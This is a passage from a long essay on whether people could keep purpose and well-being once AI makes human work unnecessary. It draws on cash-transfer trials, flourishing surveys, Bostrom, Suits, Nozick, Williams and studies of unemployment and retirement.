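Most of the players were not poor, and money should do more for people who are. Researchers tested this from 2020 to 2023 in an American trial organised by OpenResearch, a non-profit with funding from Altman's OpenAI. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*, 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants' household incomes averaged $29,000, so the larger payments were worth about 41 per cent of that income.

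The University of Chicago Urban Labs reports that recipients in OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* spent at least $310 a month more than the control group, with the largest increases in food, rent and transport. The study also found that recipients were over 10 per cent more likely to see a dentist, and that drinking that interfered with responsibilities fell by 20 per cent. Recipients were 14 per cent more likely to have pursued education or training in the final year. They worked 1.3 hours a week less, which is partly why their households ended up only about $6,100 a year ahead of the control group's, despite receiving $12,000 a year in payments.

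*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that extra income brought large but short-lived improvements in stress and food security. Mental health was no better after the first year, and by the second year the researchers could rule out even very small gains. Physical health did not improve at all.

The formula above would have predicted a result like this, since a 41 per cent rise in income goes with an improvement in mood of only about 0.6 of a point out of 100. Recipients also knew that the money would stop after three years, and the trial began during a pandemic. A permanent income might have relieved more of their worry about the future. Still, the trial is evidence that cash alone would not make poor Americans much happier, and OpenResearch warns that cash may have limited effect without things like health care and child care.

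### Purpose in rich and poor countries

Gallup surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, mainly in 2023, for the Global Flourishing Study, a project by researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities. The study's main index has two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) published the first results in *The Global Flourishing Study*. They found that people in countries with a higher GDP per person report less meaning in their lives, a result they called particularly striking.

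*The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* puts GDP per person at $80,412 in the United States and $1,326 in Tanzania. Yet when asked whether they understood their purpose in life, Tanzanians gave an average of 8.02 out of 10 and Americans gave 6.99.

The table compares some of the countries. The scores for purpose come from *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1* and the rest from VanderWeele and colleagues. A relative strength or weakness in relationships means the country did unusually well or badly on at least one question about them, compared with its results on the study's other measures.

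| Country | Income | Purpose (0–10) | Flourishing without the financial questions (0–10) | Satisfaction with relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Middle | 8.87 | 8.47 | Highest of the 22 |
| Kenya | Middle | 8.51 | 7.77 | Relative strength |
| Philippines | Middle | 8.45 | 8.11 | Relative strength |
| Israel | High | 8.44 | 8.00 | Neither |
| Turkey | Middle | 7.20 | 6.59 | Neither |
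| United States | High | 6.99 | 7.18 | Relative weakness |
| Australia | High | 6.85 | 7.02 | Relative weakness |
| United Kingdom | High | 6.64 | 6.88 | Neither |
| Japan | High | 5.67 | 5.93 | Lowest of the 22 |

Israel and Turkey don't fit the pattern, and there are reasons to distrust the order of the others. People in different cultures use a ten-point scale differently, and "purpose" may not mean the same thing in Indonesian as in English. VanderWeele and colleagues warn readers not to treat the averages as rankings. The order also depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* covers 162 countries from 2009 to 2019, and the three that score highest on flourishing are New Zealand, Ireland and Australia. All three are rich. In the newer study, Australia comes 19th out of 22 when the financial questions are left out.

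Even if the pattern is real, wealth itself may not lower meaning. VanderWeele and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from the decline of religion in richer countries. Across the 22 countries, people who attend services more than once a week average 7.67 on the full index, compared with 6.86 for those who never attend. If religion explains the gap, further growth would not necessarily reduce meaning in a country that is already secular, but it would not restore the lost meaning either.

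Researchers could learn more by following the same people as their incomes change, and the study's later waves allow this. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study now includes mainland China, which brings the first wave to 207,919 people. But only 62 per cent of them answered the second survey, and in Hong Kong fewer than a quarter did. The surveys were also only about fourteen months apart on average, and a person's sense of meaning usually changes more slowly than that.

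For now, the Swedish lottery winners provide better evidence, since chance decided who got the money. Lindqvist and colleagues asked them how satisfied they were with their money, their friends and their relatives. The researchers could rule out an effect on satisfaction with friends or relatives as large as the effect on satisfaction with money. That does not prove that wealth does nothing for friendship, but it gives people little reason to expect that a large sum of money will improve their marriage.

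### Who would get the money

Abundance still matters. In the Global Flourishing Study, nearly a quarter of people said their families had found it difficult or very difficult to get by when they were children. Those who had found it very difficult scored 0.27 lower on flourishing as adults than those whose families had just got by, after allowing for other features of their childhoods. People who remembered poor health in childhood scored 0.34 lower than those who remembered good health. These are adults' memories, and an unhappy adult may remember a worse childhood, but the direction is unsurprising. Surveys also leave out the many people who die early from hunger and untreated illness.

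The logarithmic relation strengthens the case for sharing wealth widely. An extra $1,000 a year is a rise of 75 per cent for someone living on Tanzania's GDP per person, but just over 1 per cent for someone living on America's. By that relation, it would raise the Tanzanian's well-being about 45 times as much. Experiments give this some support. Lindqvist and colleagues cite studies in which cash grants raised well-being in Kenya and Malawi, at least in the short run, though a similar study in Ecuador found no gain.

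How much AI's wealth improves lives also depends on how it is shared. Suppose AI raises the combined income of the ten families by the lake a hundredfold, from $600,000 to $60 million. If they share it equally, each family has $6 million and, by the formula, gains about 8.2 points. If one family owns the machines and keeps the whole increase, it has over $59 million and gains about 12 points, while the other nine gain nothing. The average gain is then only 1.2 points, even though the combined income is the same. The owners can also outbid the other families for the plot and any other land they might want. These incomes are far outside the data, so the example illustrates the effect of distribution and is not a forecast.

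Falling prices would spread some of the gains without anyone planning it, but a family with no income cannot buy even very cheap medicine. Most households now get their share of what the economy produces through wages. If employers no longer needed workers, households would instead have to own some of the machines or rely on a government to tax the owners and pass the money on. Amodei's worry about lost leverage applies here, because workers cannot win a larger share by striking if employers do not need them.

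Gallup estimates that the United States has nearly 260 million adults, so paying each of them the trial's $1,000 a month would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. That is close to the $3 trillion Amodei imagined a single AI company taking in. An American government could at least try to tax such a company. Tanzania's government could not tax most of the company's profits, so Tanzanians might get cheaper goods from abroad but still depend on decisions made in Washington or Beijing for the income to buy them.

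## Purpose when human effort is no longer needed

Even if governments found a way to share the money and Ruth had a comfortable income without going back to the dental surgery, she might find that nothing she could do would make a practical difference to anyone. Bostrom calls this challenge philosophical and spiritual rather than technological.

### The argument from redundancy

On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom described a purpose as something worthwhile that a person has to work towards over time, using several of her abilities. A result that a machine would give her sooner and in better condition does not meet this definition, because she does not have to work towards it.

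He argues that a purposeful life requires effort that makes a difference. At technological maturity, when people have developed nearly every technology that physics allows, he says hardly any human effort will make a difference, because a machine will always offer a shortcut. He concludes that people at that stage will have little or no purpose. If purpose is part of a good life, a world without problems would lack something that Ruth has now.

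The conclusion follows from the premises. Anyone resisting it has to find human efforts that would still make a difference, deny that a good life needs such efforts, or argue that other goods would outweigh their loss. Bostrom tries all three responses.

Bostrom worries less about shallow redundancy, the loss of paid jobs. Chace, reviewing the book, notes that people without jobs could still create things, have fun and do unpaid work they enjoy. Ruth could coach a junior football team or restore a motorbike. Bostrom thinks people would need a new culture of leisure that teaches them to live well without jobs and encourages hobbies, sport, conversation and the arts. Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive, partly because it gives historical examples of such cultures.

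Under deep redundancy, restoring the motorbike would lose its practical point too. Chace says AI would make shopping, gardening, collecting antiques and exercise feel pointless. An AI that could predict Ruth's taste better than she can would choose her a better sofa, and a robot would grow her better tomatoes. She could still dig the garden, but she wouldn't need to do it to get good tomatoes. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes an AI nanny so well designed that it has the right flaws, which would make even Ruth's help with fractions slightly harmful by comparison. Chace adds that people with very long lives would spend only a small part of them raising children anyway.

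Human effort might not become so useless, or at least not soon. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bi (2025) asked Bostrom about downloading skills into the brain. Bostrom explained that a machine would have to read perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging the person's memories or personality. He considers this a job for mature superintelligence. Ruth's Spanish course could therefore still have a practical use long after her job had gone.

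Bostrom also told Bi that a few jobs, such as priest, prostitute and politician, might survive because customers want a human to do them. Reece (2024), in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, is more confident and expects there will always be tasks that humans do best. But the priest in Bostrom's example could keep his job without being better than a machine at anything, because his congregation wants a human priest.

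Parenting may survive for a similar reason. Bostrom suggested to Bi that if a robot replaced a parent so perfectly that nobody noticed, something would still have gone wrong, because the child's relationship was with the parent. Lederman argues in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that failing to cure a child's cancer because you insisted on doing it yourself would be monstrous, but that most of what parents do has much lower stakes. In those cases, the good of helping each other might outweigh doing the task a little worse than a robot would.

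### What Bostrom offers instead

Bostrom starts with an empty life and adds one kind of good at a time. He first sets aside the benefit of ending disease, poverty and cruelty, though that alone might be reason enough to want such a world. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review*, reads what follows as a series of answers for people with increasingly strict views on what counts as cheating.

Bostrom begins with pleasure, and Alexander points out that a technology able to produce bliss could also produce the feeling of meaning, since some people already describe a drug trip or a mystical vision as the most meaningful experience of their lives. People in a deep utopia therefore need not feel empty, so the worry has to be that they would feel fulfilled and be mistaken.

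Bostrom next describes experience texture, which means taking pleasure in something worth attending to, such as a beautiful painting or a mathematical truth. He notes that some traditional pictures of heaven consist of contemplating perfect goodness and feeling love in response. With a suitably enhanced brain, Ruth could read novels as perceptively as the best critic alive, though she would still only be part of the audience.

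Some activities are worth doing for their own sake. Alexander imagines a British aristocrat who walks his dog, plays snooker, drinks tea and reads Jane Austen by the fire. He isn't trying to achieve much, but few people would compare his life to one wasted on drugs. Even if a robot could exercise the dog, he would still have to go on the walk himself to enjoy it.

People who want to strive for something can adopt an artificial purpose, a goal they take on for the sake of pursuing it. Bostrom's example is golf. A golfer aims to get the ball into eighteen holes using only clubs, so a machine that dropped the ball in for her would not achieve her goal. Because such goals require human effort, they are exceptions to the premise that it can't make a difference, though whether the difference is worth making is a separate question.

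Bostrom's last reply to the objection that golfers make up their goals is that other people can give us goals. Suppose Ruth cares about her friend Leila, and Leila wants Ruth herself to climb a mountain. Ruth now has a reason to climb, and no robot can do it for her. In the book, Bostrom calls this the "gift of purpose", though he admitted on Clearer Thinking that the bare example is a bit hokey.

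Alexander finds this idea gimmicky. In his version, one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and each can then claim to have helped the other. The complaint is fair for wishes that people invent to keep each other busy, but most wishes about other people aren't invented for that purpose. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, gave the example of a wedding speech. A couple who ask an old friend to speak want to hear what he thinks of them, and they would be right to feel let down if an AI gave a better speech instead. They would want to hear from him even if he had plenty else to do.

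Bostrom thinks traditions create many purposes of this sort, since a family that built robots to perform its religious rituals would not be continuing the tradition. He also thinks "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or making one's life beautiful, are present now but hard to notice, and may matter more once urgent needs have gone. Alexander wonders whether religion would last. A superintelligence might establish which religion, if any, is true, and churchgoing could then become as routine as filing a tax return.

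Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, objects that Bostrom writes for people much like himself, left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. The book has little to offer someone who cares about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, and Hanson expects future cultures to differ from ours at least as much as past ones did. That makes the aristocrat's snooker a poor guide to the far future. The objection weakens the general point less, because a machine can't be honourable on a person's behalf either.

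Hammerton raises a more basic difficulty. Bostrom suggests that beauty and pleasure might make up for a shortage of meaning, but never explains how to weigh them against it. Without such an account, nobody can tell whether life in deep utopia would be better overall than a good life now, though it might be, since a cure for every painful disease is worth a great deal.

### The grasshopper's defence of games

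The idea of artificial purpose has a longer history. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits made the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ant stores food, his hero. Suits's grasshopper would rather starve than give up games.

Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The player has a goal that she could describe without mentioning the game, such as standing on top of a mountain. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as taking a helicopter, and she accepts them because without them there would be no game. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing, but he would be if he were given one and kept using his scythe for the challenge. Abundance could turn many kinds of work into games in this way, even if the physical work stayed the same.

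*From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* (Hurka, 2019) describes the utopia in Suits's book, where people can have a beautiful house or a complete understanding of the universe by snapping their fingers. After a while they go back to carpentry and bricklaying, because building a house takes skill, unlike wishing for one. Suits concluded that a life in utopia would consist mainly of games, and that playing games was therefore the highest good.

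Suits's prediction that people would spend most of their time on games once they had everything else is easier to accept than his conclusion that games matter most. The conclusion does not follow from the prediction, just as someone who reads after dinner has not shown that books matter more than food. People in Suits's utopia could also still love one another, and his definition of a game does not cover love.

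In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas disagree about why games are worth playing. Hurka rejects Suits's claim that games are the supreme good, but argues that they are one good among several because success in a good game is difficult. Building a successful business is an achievement and tying a shoelace, for most people, is not, largely because the business takes more skill, ingenuity and effort, he argues. Curing a disease has value both for the result and for the difficulty of reaching it. In golf the result is trivial, so apart from the fun, all the value comes from the difficulty.

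Hurka makes this more exact with a scoring model, which he admits is artificial. Each goal a person achieves by more than luck scores one point, plus a point for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose Ruth builds a shed. It needs a frame and a roof, and each of those needs two simpler jobs. The shed scores 7, the frame and roof score 3 each, and the four simple jobs score 1 each, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected errands would score only 7. Adding connected parts to a project raises its score and also makes it harder, because it takes more planning and more can go wrong.

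Oddly, the model implies that Ruth could improve her life by making everything she does more roundabout. If she split each of the four simple jobs into two smaller ones, her score would rise from 17 to 49, even if a sensible builder would never bother. Hurka allows that repetitive steps might count for little, but Ruth could invent varied ones. He could reply that golf is also a roundabout way to move a ball. But counting steps doesn't distinguish good games from silly ones, so the model needs some other way to do it.

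Hurka also finds value in the player's attitude, because he thinks it is good to choose a worthwhile activity for the feature that makes it worthwhile, which in a game is its difficulty. A professional who plays golf only for money follows the rules but doesn't care about the challenge. In Suits's utopia nobody would need prize money, so every golfer would be an amateur who chose the game because it is hard.

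Tasioulas replies that play, not achievement, is the main good in games. *Games and the Good Life* objects to both men's definitions of play and offers another. The philosopher Nguyen finds much of games' value in the aesthetic experience of acting well, such as the feeling of a graceful move. Hurka (2022) agrees these experiences are worth having, but doubts that they explain as much of games' value as difficulty does. None of these goods depends on Ruth playing better than a machine, so the dispute matters less for her than it might seem.

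In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher built on Suits and compared two ways to live after automation. In a "cyborg utopia", people would merge with their machines so that their efforts still mattered. He preferred a "virtual utopia", in which people give up that ambition and devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits. A pursuit is "virtual" in this sense if the participants have agreed to care about something trivial, so football can count as well as a computer simulation. Danaher argued that the most important things could still be real in such a life, since players make real choices, develop real skills, and can be generous or spiteful to one another.

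Lederman prefers to call Suits's games "artificial projects", because they include things nobody would call a game, such as the race between Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott to the South Pole. Unnecessary obstacles can still be serious, as Scott's death on the way back shows.

### Chess, a cable car and a cure

Chess offers the best available test, because the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, almost thirty years ago. Nautilus reports that more people play chess now than ever, that the website Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and that grandmasters use chess programs as coaches. Some of those members opened an account and never came back, but chess clearly remained popular after machines surpassed people at it. Suits's definition helps explain why. Nobody outside the game ever needed a good chess move, so a machine that makes better ones takes nothing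 away from Ruth's games with her brother.

Some players did lose something. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired. Lederman quotes him as saying that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had wanted to be the best, and that was no longer possible once a machine could beat him. Jason Polak, a commenter on Lederman's essay, complains that computers have made the world championship less interesting by turning it into a contest of technical preparation.

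Alexander doubts that sport would survive a deeper utopia. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift two years later. If people could also redesign their bodies, the prize might go to whoever bought the best one. This is a serious problem for competitions, but it matters less to amateur marathon runners, who still have to run the 26 miles even if they know their likely time to the minute.

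People sometimes take the slow way even when they know a faster one is available. Snowdon in Wales has had a railway to its summit since 1896, and large numbers of people still walk up. But difficulty is a good reason to take the slow way only while nobody needs the result. If a walker broke her leg on the mountain, it would be disgraceful for a rescuer to refuse the helicopter because he enjoys a hard climb.

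Some climbers also want the danger, which a utopia with robot rescuers would remove. Bostrom briefly suggests areas where the rescuers don't operate. Alexander liked this idea more than anything else in the book, but he points out that a climber dying in a crevasse might shout that she has changed her mind. Either somebody saves her, which means the danger was never quite real, or society lets her die for a rule she now regrets.

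Medical research loses the most when it becomes a pastime. Imagine that Ruth and some friends spend ten years in a laboratory working out how to treat a disease that AI cured long ago, and never look up the answer. They would have a hard problem, good company and, if they succeeded, a deep understanding of the disease, but they would not save anyone. If the AI had not yet found the cure, and held back so that they could have the satisfaction of finding it, patients would die in the meantime.

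Lederman uses the discovery of penicillin to ask what researchers would lose if their work were automated. Suppose we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Few people would think less of Fleming's life, because he still relieved an enormous amount of suffering on Earth. So being first was not what mattered most. But automation would also take away people's chance to relieve suffering. Lederman calls such work service, and agrees that the people who do it would be worse off without it, but he denies that the world would be worse overall. He thinks it would be a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

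### Being second best

Amodei argues that a task can keep its meaning when an AI could do it better. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys swimming, video games and talking to friends, which have no economic value, and might spend a day trying to get faster at biking up a mountain without minding that others are much faster. He expects that people could still spend years on a very difficult project after powerful AI arrives, as they do now when they take up research, try to become Hollywood actors or found companies.

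This works for the bicycle. It works less well for doing research or starting a company, because many people who do so want the result as well as the challenge. Coming second to a machine is also different from coming second to a person. The best nurse in the world can't look after every patient in Leeds, so an average nurse there still does a great deal of good for patients who would do badly without her. A better AI nurse could run as a million copies and look after them all.

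If Amodei is right, people can still find purpose in playing, learning, improving and spending time with others when their effort is no longer needed, but his argument does not apply to someone whose purpose is to do useful work. He acknowledges that people may find meaning in the economic value they produce, but thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships.

Some people would probably feel this loss much more than others. Polak thinks that only sheltered academics could imagine most people finding meaning in games. Lederman replied that academics are, if anything, worse than others at finding meaning outside their jobs. Another commenter, Hyman Rosen, has been retired for over four years. He watches films, plays video games and reads, and says he is happy without looking for meaning. Three people in a comment section can't show how common each view is, but any account of purpose after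 AI has to allow for all three.

Lederman expects to be among those who suffer. He compares his feelings to grief for the dialects of an Italian valley where his wife's family lives, which have separate words for boiled, dried and seasoned chestnuts. Young people no longer speak them. The old people regret this, but they don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks it can be reasonable to grieve in the same way for work that was needed, even if one's grandchildren will be better off without it.

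### Whether a purpose has to be real

Alexander suggests that a bored utopian could enter a simulation, forget most of who she was, and live as Napoleon for a century. She would command armies and could lose an empire, though neither would exist. This is Nozick's experience machine, offered as a source of purpose.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the machine. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And they may want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. Hurka adds that a woman in the machine may believe she is climbing Everest, but she never reaches any summit. He argues that she lacks the connection between mind and world that a person has when she knows something true or achieves something real.

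Later experiments suggest that Nozick's question was slightly biased. He asked people to leave their current lives, and people tend to prefer what they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been put in a machine by mistake and could either stay or return to their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent chose to stay. When he told them that they were really rich artists in Monaco, half still chose to stay.

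Far fewer people chose to leave the machine than we would expect if they cared about reality as much as Nozick supposed, but status quo bias can't explain everything, because about half left when they knew nothing about what awaited them. In 2014 another philosopher, Dan Weijers, tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine. Just over half of the people he asked thought the stranger should choose reality. These are small surveys about an imaginary choice, and a person might stay for decent reasons, such as love for a family she has just learned is simulated. Still, the results suggest that many people value reality for itself, and that most would give it up to avoid a terrible life.

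Games pass Nozick's test. A golfer's goal is artificial, but she really does hit the ball, and she knows she chose the goal. Someone living as Napoleon in a simulation has goals that seem to matter enormously, but their actions have no effect outside it. If reality matters, a person would do better to climb Snowdon than to conquer Europe in a simulation.

Even so, Suits doubted that people would be satisfied. Near the end of his book, the grasshopper has a vision of utopia's downfall, in which some inhabitants decide that life is hardly worth living if it is only a game. They tell themselves that houses built by hand are better than computer-made ones, and that scientific problems with known answers need solving again. Eventually they persuade everyone else and ban the computers. This ending is awkward for a defence of games because the players wanted something that games can't supply.

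### Meaning without making a difference

The philosopher Susan Wolf's influential account in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) holds that a life is meaningful when a person actively engages with things she loves and those things are worth loving. A gifted doctor who is bored by medicine fails the first condition, and a man blissfully absorbed in smoking pot or doing endless crossword puzzles fails the second.

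Wolf's second condition, that an activity be worth loving, is a problem for Hurka's view of games, since a crossword can be very difficult without meeting it. Chess may meet it, because it has a long history and some of its games are beautiful. If a pastime needs more than difficulty to be worth loving, people in a post-instrumental world would have to choose their games with some care, and an AI that invented ever harder puzzles for them would not be enough. Wolf's critics ask who decides what is worth loving. She admitted that she had no theory of objective value, but thought that people could still discuss particular cases without one.

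Wolf's account doesn't require a person to produce anything that would otherwise be missing. She thought people could engage with valuable things by creating, protecting, promoting, honouring or otherwise affirming them. Machines would take over much of the creating and protecting, but Ruth could still engage with worthwhile things by loving her son, learning a Schubert song or keeping up her grandmother's recipes.

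Thaddeus Metz, another philosopher of meaning, sets a stricter condition. According to Hammerton, Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would fail this condition if human effort were redundant. But he asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around her, and he builds this idea into his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Hammerton thinks the theory is plausible, but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals.

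Much of the appeal of Metz's view depends on people needing help, as they do now. We would think poorly of a man who admired nurses all day but never helped a sick neighbour. If nobody needed nursing, his admiration would no longer look like an excuse for not helping. The nurse's life may still seem to have had more meaning than his. If so, the extra meaning depended on other people being ill, and it is hard to wish for more illness so that lives could have more meaning.

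### Boredom over a very long life

Even a life full of worthwhile things might become tedious if it lasted long enough. Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 essay, *The Makropulos Case*, that an endless life certainly would. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her, and she eventually refuses another dose and dies.

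Williams thought this would happen to anyone who lived forever, whatever their character. He argued that people keep going because they have desires that give them a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. He called these categorical desires. A person wants food or comfort, by contrast, only on the assumption that she will go on living. If an immortal person's character stays much the same, she eventually does everything that someone with that character could care about doing. If it keeps changing enough to supply new desires, the person who enjoys the distant future will be so unlike her that she has little reason to look forward to it.

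The philosopher John Martin Fischer answered in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may not want to do it again, but she can keep enjoying good food, music, sex and prayer if she leaves some time in between. Bostrom, quoted by Alexander, makes the same point about tea. Your 162,330th cup, on your 200th birthday, may be no worse than one you drank a century earlier. But tea alone hardly seems a reason to live another century, and Williams could reply that it is the kind of thing people enjoy only on the assumption that they are staying alive anyway.

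The other half of Williams's dilemma, that we would change too much over a very long life to have reason to want it now, is weaker. A ten-year-old girl usually wants to grow up, even though at sixty she will share few of her present interests and may find some of them embarrassing. If gradual change over fifty years doesn't make growing up pointless, it is not obvious why gradual change over five hundred would make a longer life pointless. Elina's situation was also unusual because she stayed young while everyone she loved grew old and died. If everyone lived for a very long time, people would not have to bury each generation of friends.

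In a plastic utopia, people could edit out their boredom. Williams anticipated something like this and warned that a person who is never bored may not be noticing or thinking enough. Someone who could enjoy the same advertisement for a thousand years would illustrate his concern. As a gentler remedy, Bostrom suggested to Bi that people with very long lives might choose to learn the answers to the great questions gradually, so that they still have some left to discover.

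Williams's argument is about endless life, which none of the medical forecasts predict. The lifespan of 150 that Amodei hopes for would give Ruth another 106 years. She could also stop prolonging her life when she had had enough, as Elina did, which makes a very long life much less frightening than one she could not leave.

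## What people get from work besides pay

Machines may take most people's jobs long before anyone lives to 150. Bostrom thinks people could bear losing their jobs more easily than having no practical use at all. Millions of people already live without a job, whether unemployed, retired or at home with children, so there is a lot of evidence to check this against.

The word "work" covers three things that don't always occur together. Work in the narrow sense is effort spent on something that needs doing, a job is an arrangement in which someone pays for that effort, and a contribution is a benefit to other people. Ruth does all three when she calms a frightened patient at the front desk. When she cooks her son's dinner, she works and contributes, but nobody pays her. A salesman who talks pensioners into insurance they don't need has a job and may work hard at it, but he contributes nothing.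 AI could take away jobs and still leave people with things to do for each other, so it matters how much of what people value in working depends on having a job.

### Four goods and whether they need a job

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog name four things people look for in work besides wages. Many people want these goods, nobody can buy them, and someone with a full-time job has little time to find them elsewhere. For each one, the table gives an example from their article of a job that lacks it, and an ordinary way to get it through unpaid activity.

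| Good | Meaning | A job without it | Without a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellence | Developing a skill and doing something well with it | One that doesn't suit the worker's talents | Learning the cello |
| Social contribution | Being useful to society | Some jobs in finance before the 2008 crash | Looking after a sick neighbour |
| Community | Doing things together with people who are more or less free and equal | A gravedigger who works alone | Singing in a choir |
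| Recognition | The good opinion of other people | Honest insurance brokers in an industry with a bad name | Running a popular junior football club |

The argument depends largely on how much time people spend at work. Gheaus and Herzog accept that if people worked much shorter hours, or had a basic income, it would matter far less whether they could get these goods from their jobs.

The claim that people can get the nonfinancial benefits of work without a job is most convincing for excellence. A cellist needs years of practice, and a person without a job has time for it. Community is less straightforward, because a workplace brings together people who would never have chosen each other, while clubs tend to attract people who are already alike. But employees usually depend on the company more than it depends on any one of them, and it is hard to feel equal to someone who can stop your pay.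 Members of a choir don't have this problem, because they don't rely on the choir for income.

Recognition is harder to replace because it depends on what other people admire. In Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, the philosopher Michael Sandel traces much of the anger behind populism to working people's sense that both money and prestige go to people who manage money rather than people who produce valuable goods. A basic income would not give working people more prestige.

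People can contribute without a wage, but only if someone is better off for their help, so contribution is the one good on the list that capable machines threaten directly. *Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for treating it as just one good among several. In the paper's view, most people will want work, and the chance to develop themselves through it, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If that is right, someone who had the cello and the choir but was no use to anyone could still miss what she valued most in her job.

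### A village without work

The best-known study of life without jobs comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village where nearly everyone had depended on one textile factory. After the factory closed, a team from Vienna studied the village from late 1931 to May 1932. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes how the team opened a file on each of the 478 families. To avoid looking like reporters, the researchers handed out second-hand clothes, taught pattern design and ran a free clinic. They also hid at a window with a watch and timed people walking down the main street.

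The villagers had more free time than ever but did less with it. Jahoda and colleagues call this leisure "a tragic gift". Library loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging, and the park that people had once been proud of ran wild. Of 68 men on the main street, 46 stopped at least twice on their way. Only 5 of the 32 women stopped as often because, as Kontrast.at points out, they had lost their jobs but still had work to do at home.

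The researchers judged that 70 per cent of the families were resigned, 23 per cent unbroken and 7 per cent broken, meaning desperate or apathetic. But these families were living on about a quarter of normal wages. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld 1932), an early report with somewhat different percentages, gave average monthly incomes of 34 schillings for the unbroken, 30 for the resigned and 23 for the broken. Poverty may therefore explain much of the despair. The authorities could also cut off relief for anyone who took casual work, and neighbours informed on each other. The district received 28 such reports from Marienthal in 1930–31, 21 of them unfounded. Marienthal therefore shows what happens when people lose their income along with their jobs and risk punishment for doing odd jobs, and a rich post-work society would have no reason to repeat either condition.

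Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides income: a timetable, regular contact with people outside the family, a sense of shared purpose, status, and a push to be active. She thought hobbies and volunteering could supply some of these, but rarely enough. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) pooled the studies that had tested her theory. Employed people had more of all five than unemployed people, and the five together with income accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in mental health. This is a correlation, so the influence may partly run the other way, as when depression leads people to see fewer friends.

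Evidence about pensioners is hard to reconcile with Jahoda's claim that everyone needs the five non-financial benefits of work to stay well. Paul and colleagues found that pensioners lacked these benefits almost as much as unemployed people did, though they were not short of money in the same way. Yet in the British surveys that Crafts cites, pensioners were more satisfied than people of working age.

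### From unemployed to retired

Some people go from being unemployed to being retired without much change in how they spend their days, but nobody expects them to have a job any more. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used yearly German surveys from 1984 to 2009 to follow 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before they retired. Their average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 on a scale from 0 to 10 when they retired, and it stayed close to the new level. Among more than 2,100 people who retired straight from a job, it went from 7.17 to 7.16.

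A gain of 0.35 is large for a change of label. If the effect of the Swedish lottery prizes grew in proportion to their size, a prize would have to be around half a million dollars to match that gain.

The label was not quite the only change, since average incomes also rose by about 6 per cent and people no longer had to look for work. After allowing for these things and for health, men with no earlier unemployment still gained 0.41 of a point more than similar men who retired from a job. For women the figure was 0.03, which could easily be chance. Hetschko and colleagues explain the gain by a social norm that able-bodied people of working age should have a job, which unemployed people break until they retire and it no longer applies to them. In a later summary, they add that the gain was larger among those who had not chosen when to retire, which makes it less likely that people retired when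 their lives were improving anyway.

Writing for VoxEU, Hetschko and colleagues go further and conclude that most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment comes from lost identity. Unemployment seems to lower people's satisfaction with their lives more than it worsens their mood. Earlier research they cite found that long-term unemployed people felt about as good over a whole day as employed people did. They were sadder during any given activity, but they spent more of the day on activities they liked. The same literature consistently finds that life satisfaction falls by more than the lost income can explain and does not recover while people stay unemployed.

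This is fairly encouraging for a society in which nobody has a job, since it would be odd to look down on a neighbour for not having one. In Britain, the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people is smaller in regions with higher unemployment, and researchers have found the same in Australia, South Africa and Germany. But the effect may be limited, because nearly everyone in Marienthal was out of work and most families were still resigned, though they were also very poor. No one has studied a whole community that lost its jobs and kept its income.

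A norm can also outlast the conditions that produced it. A man whose parents were proud of never missing a shift may feel useless without a job even if none of his friends have one.

### How few hours are enough

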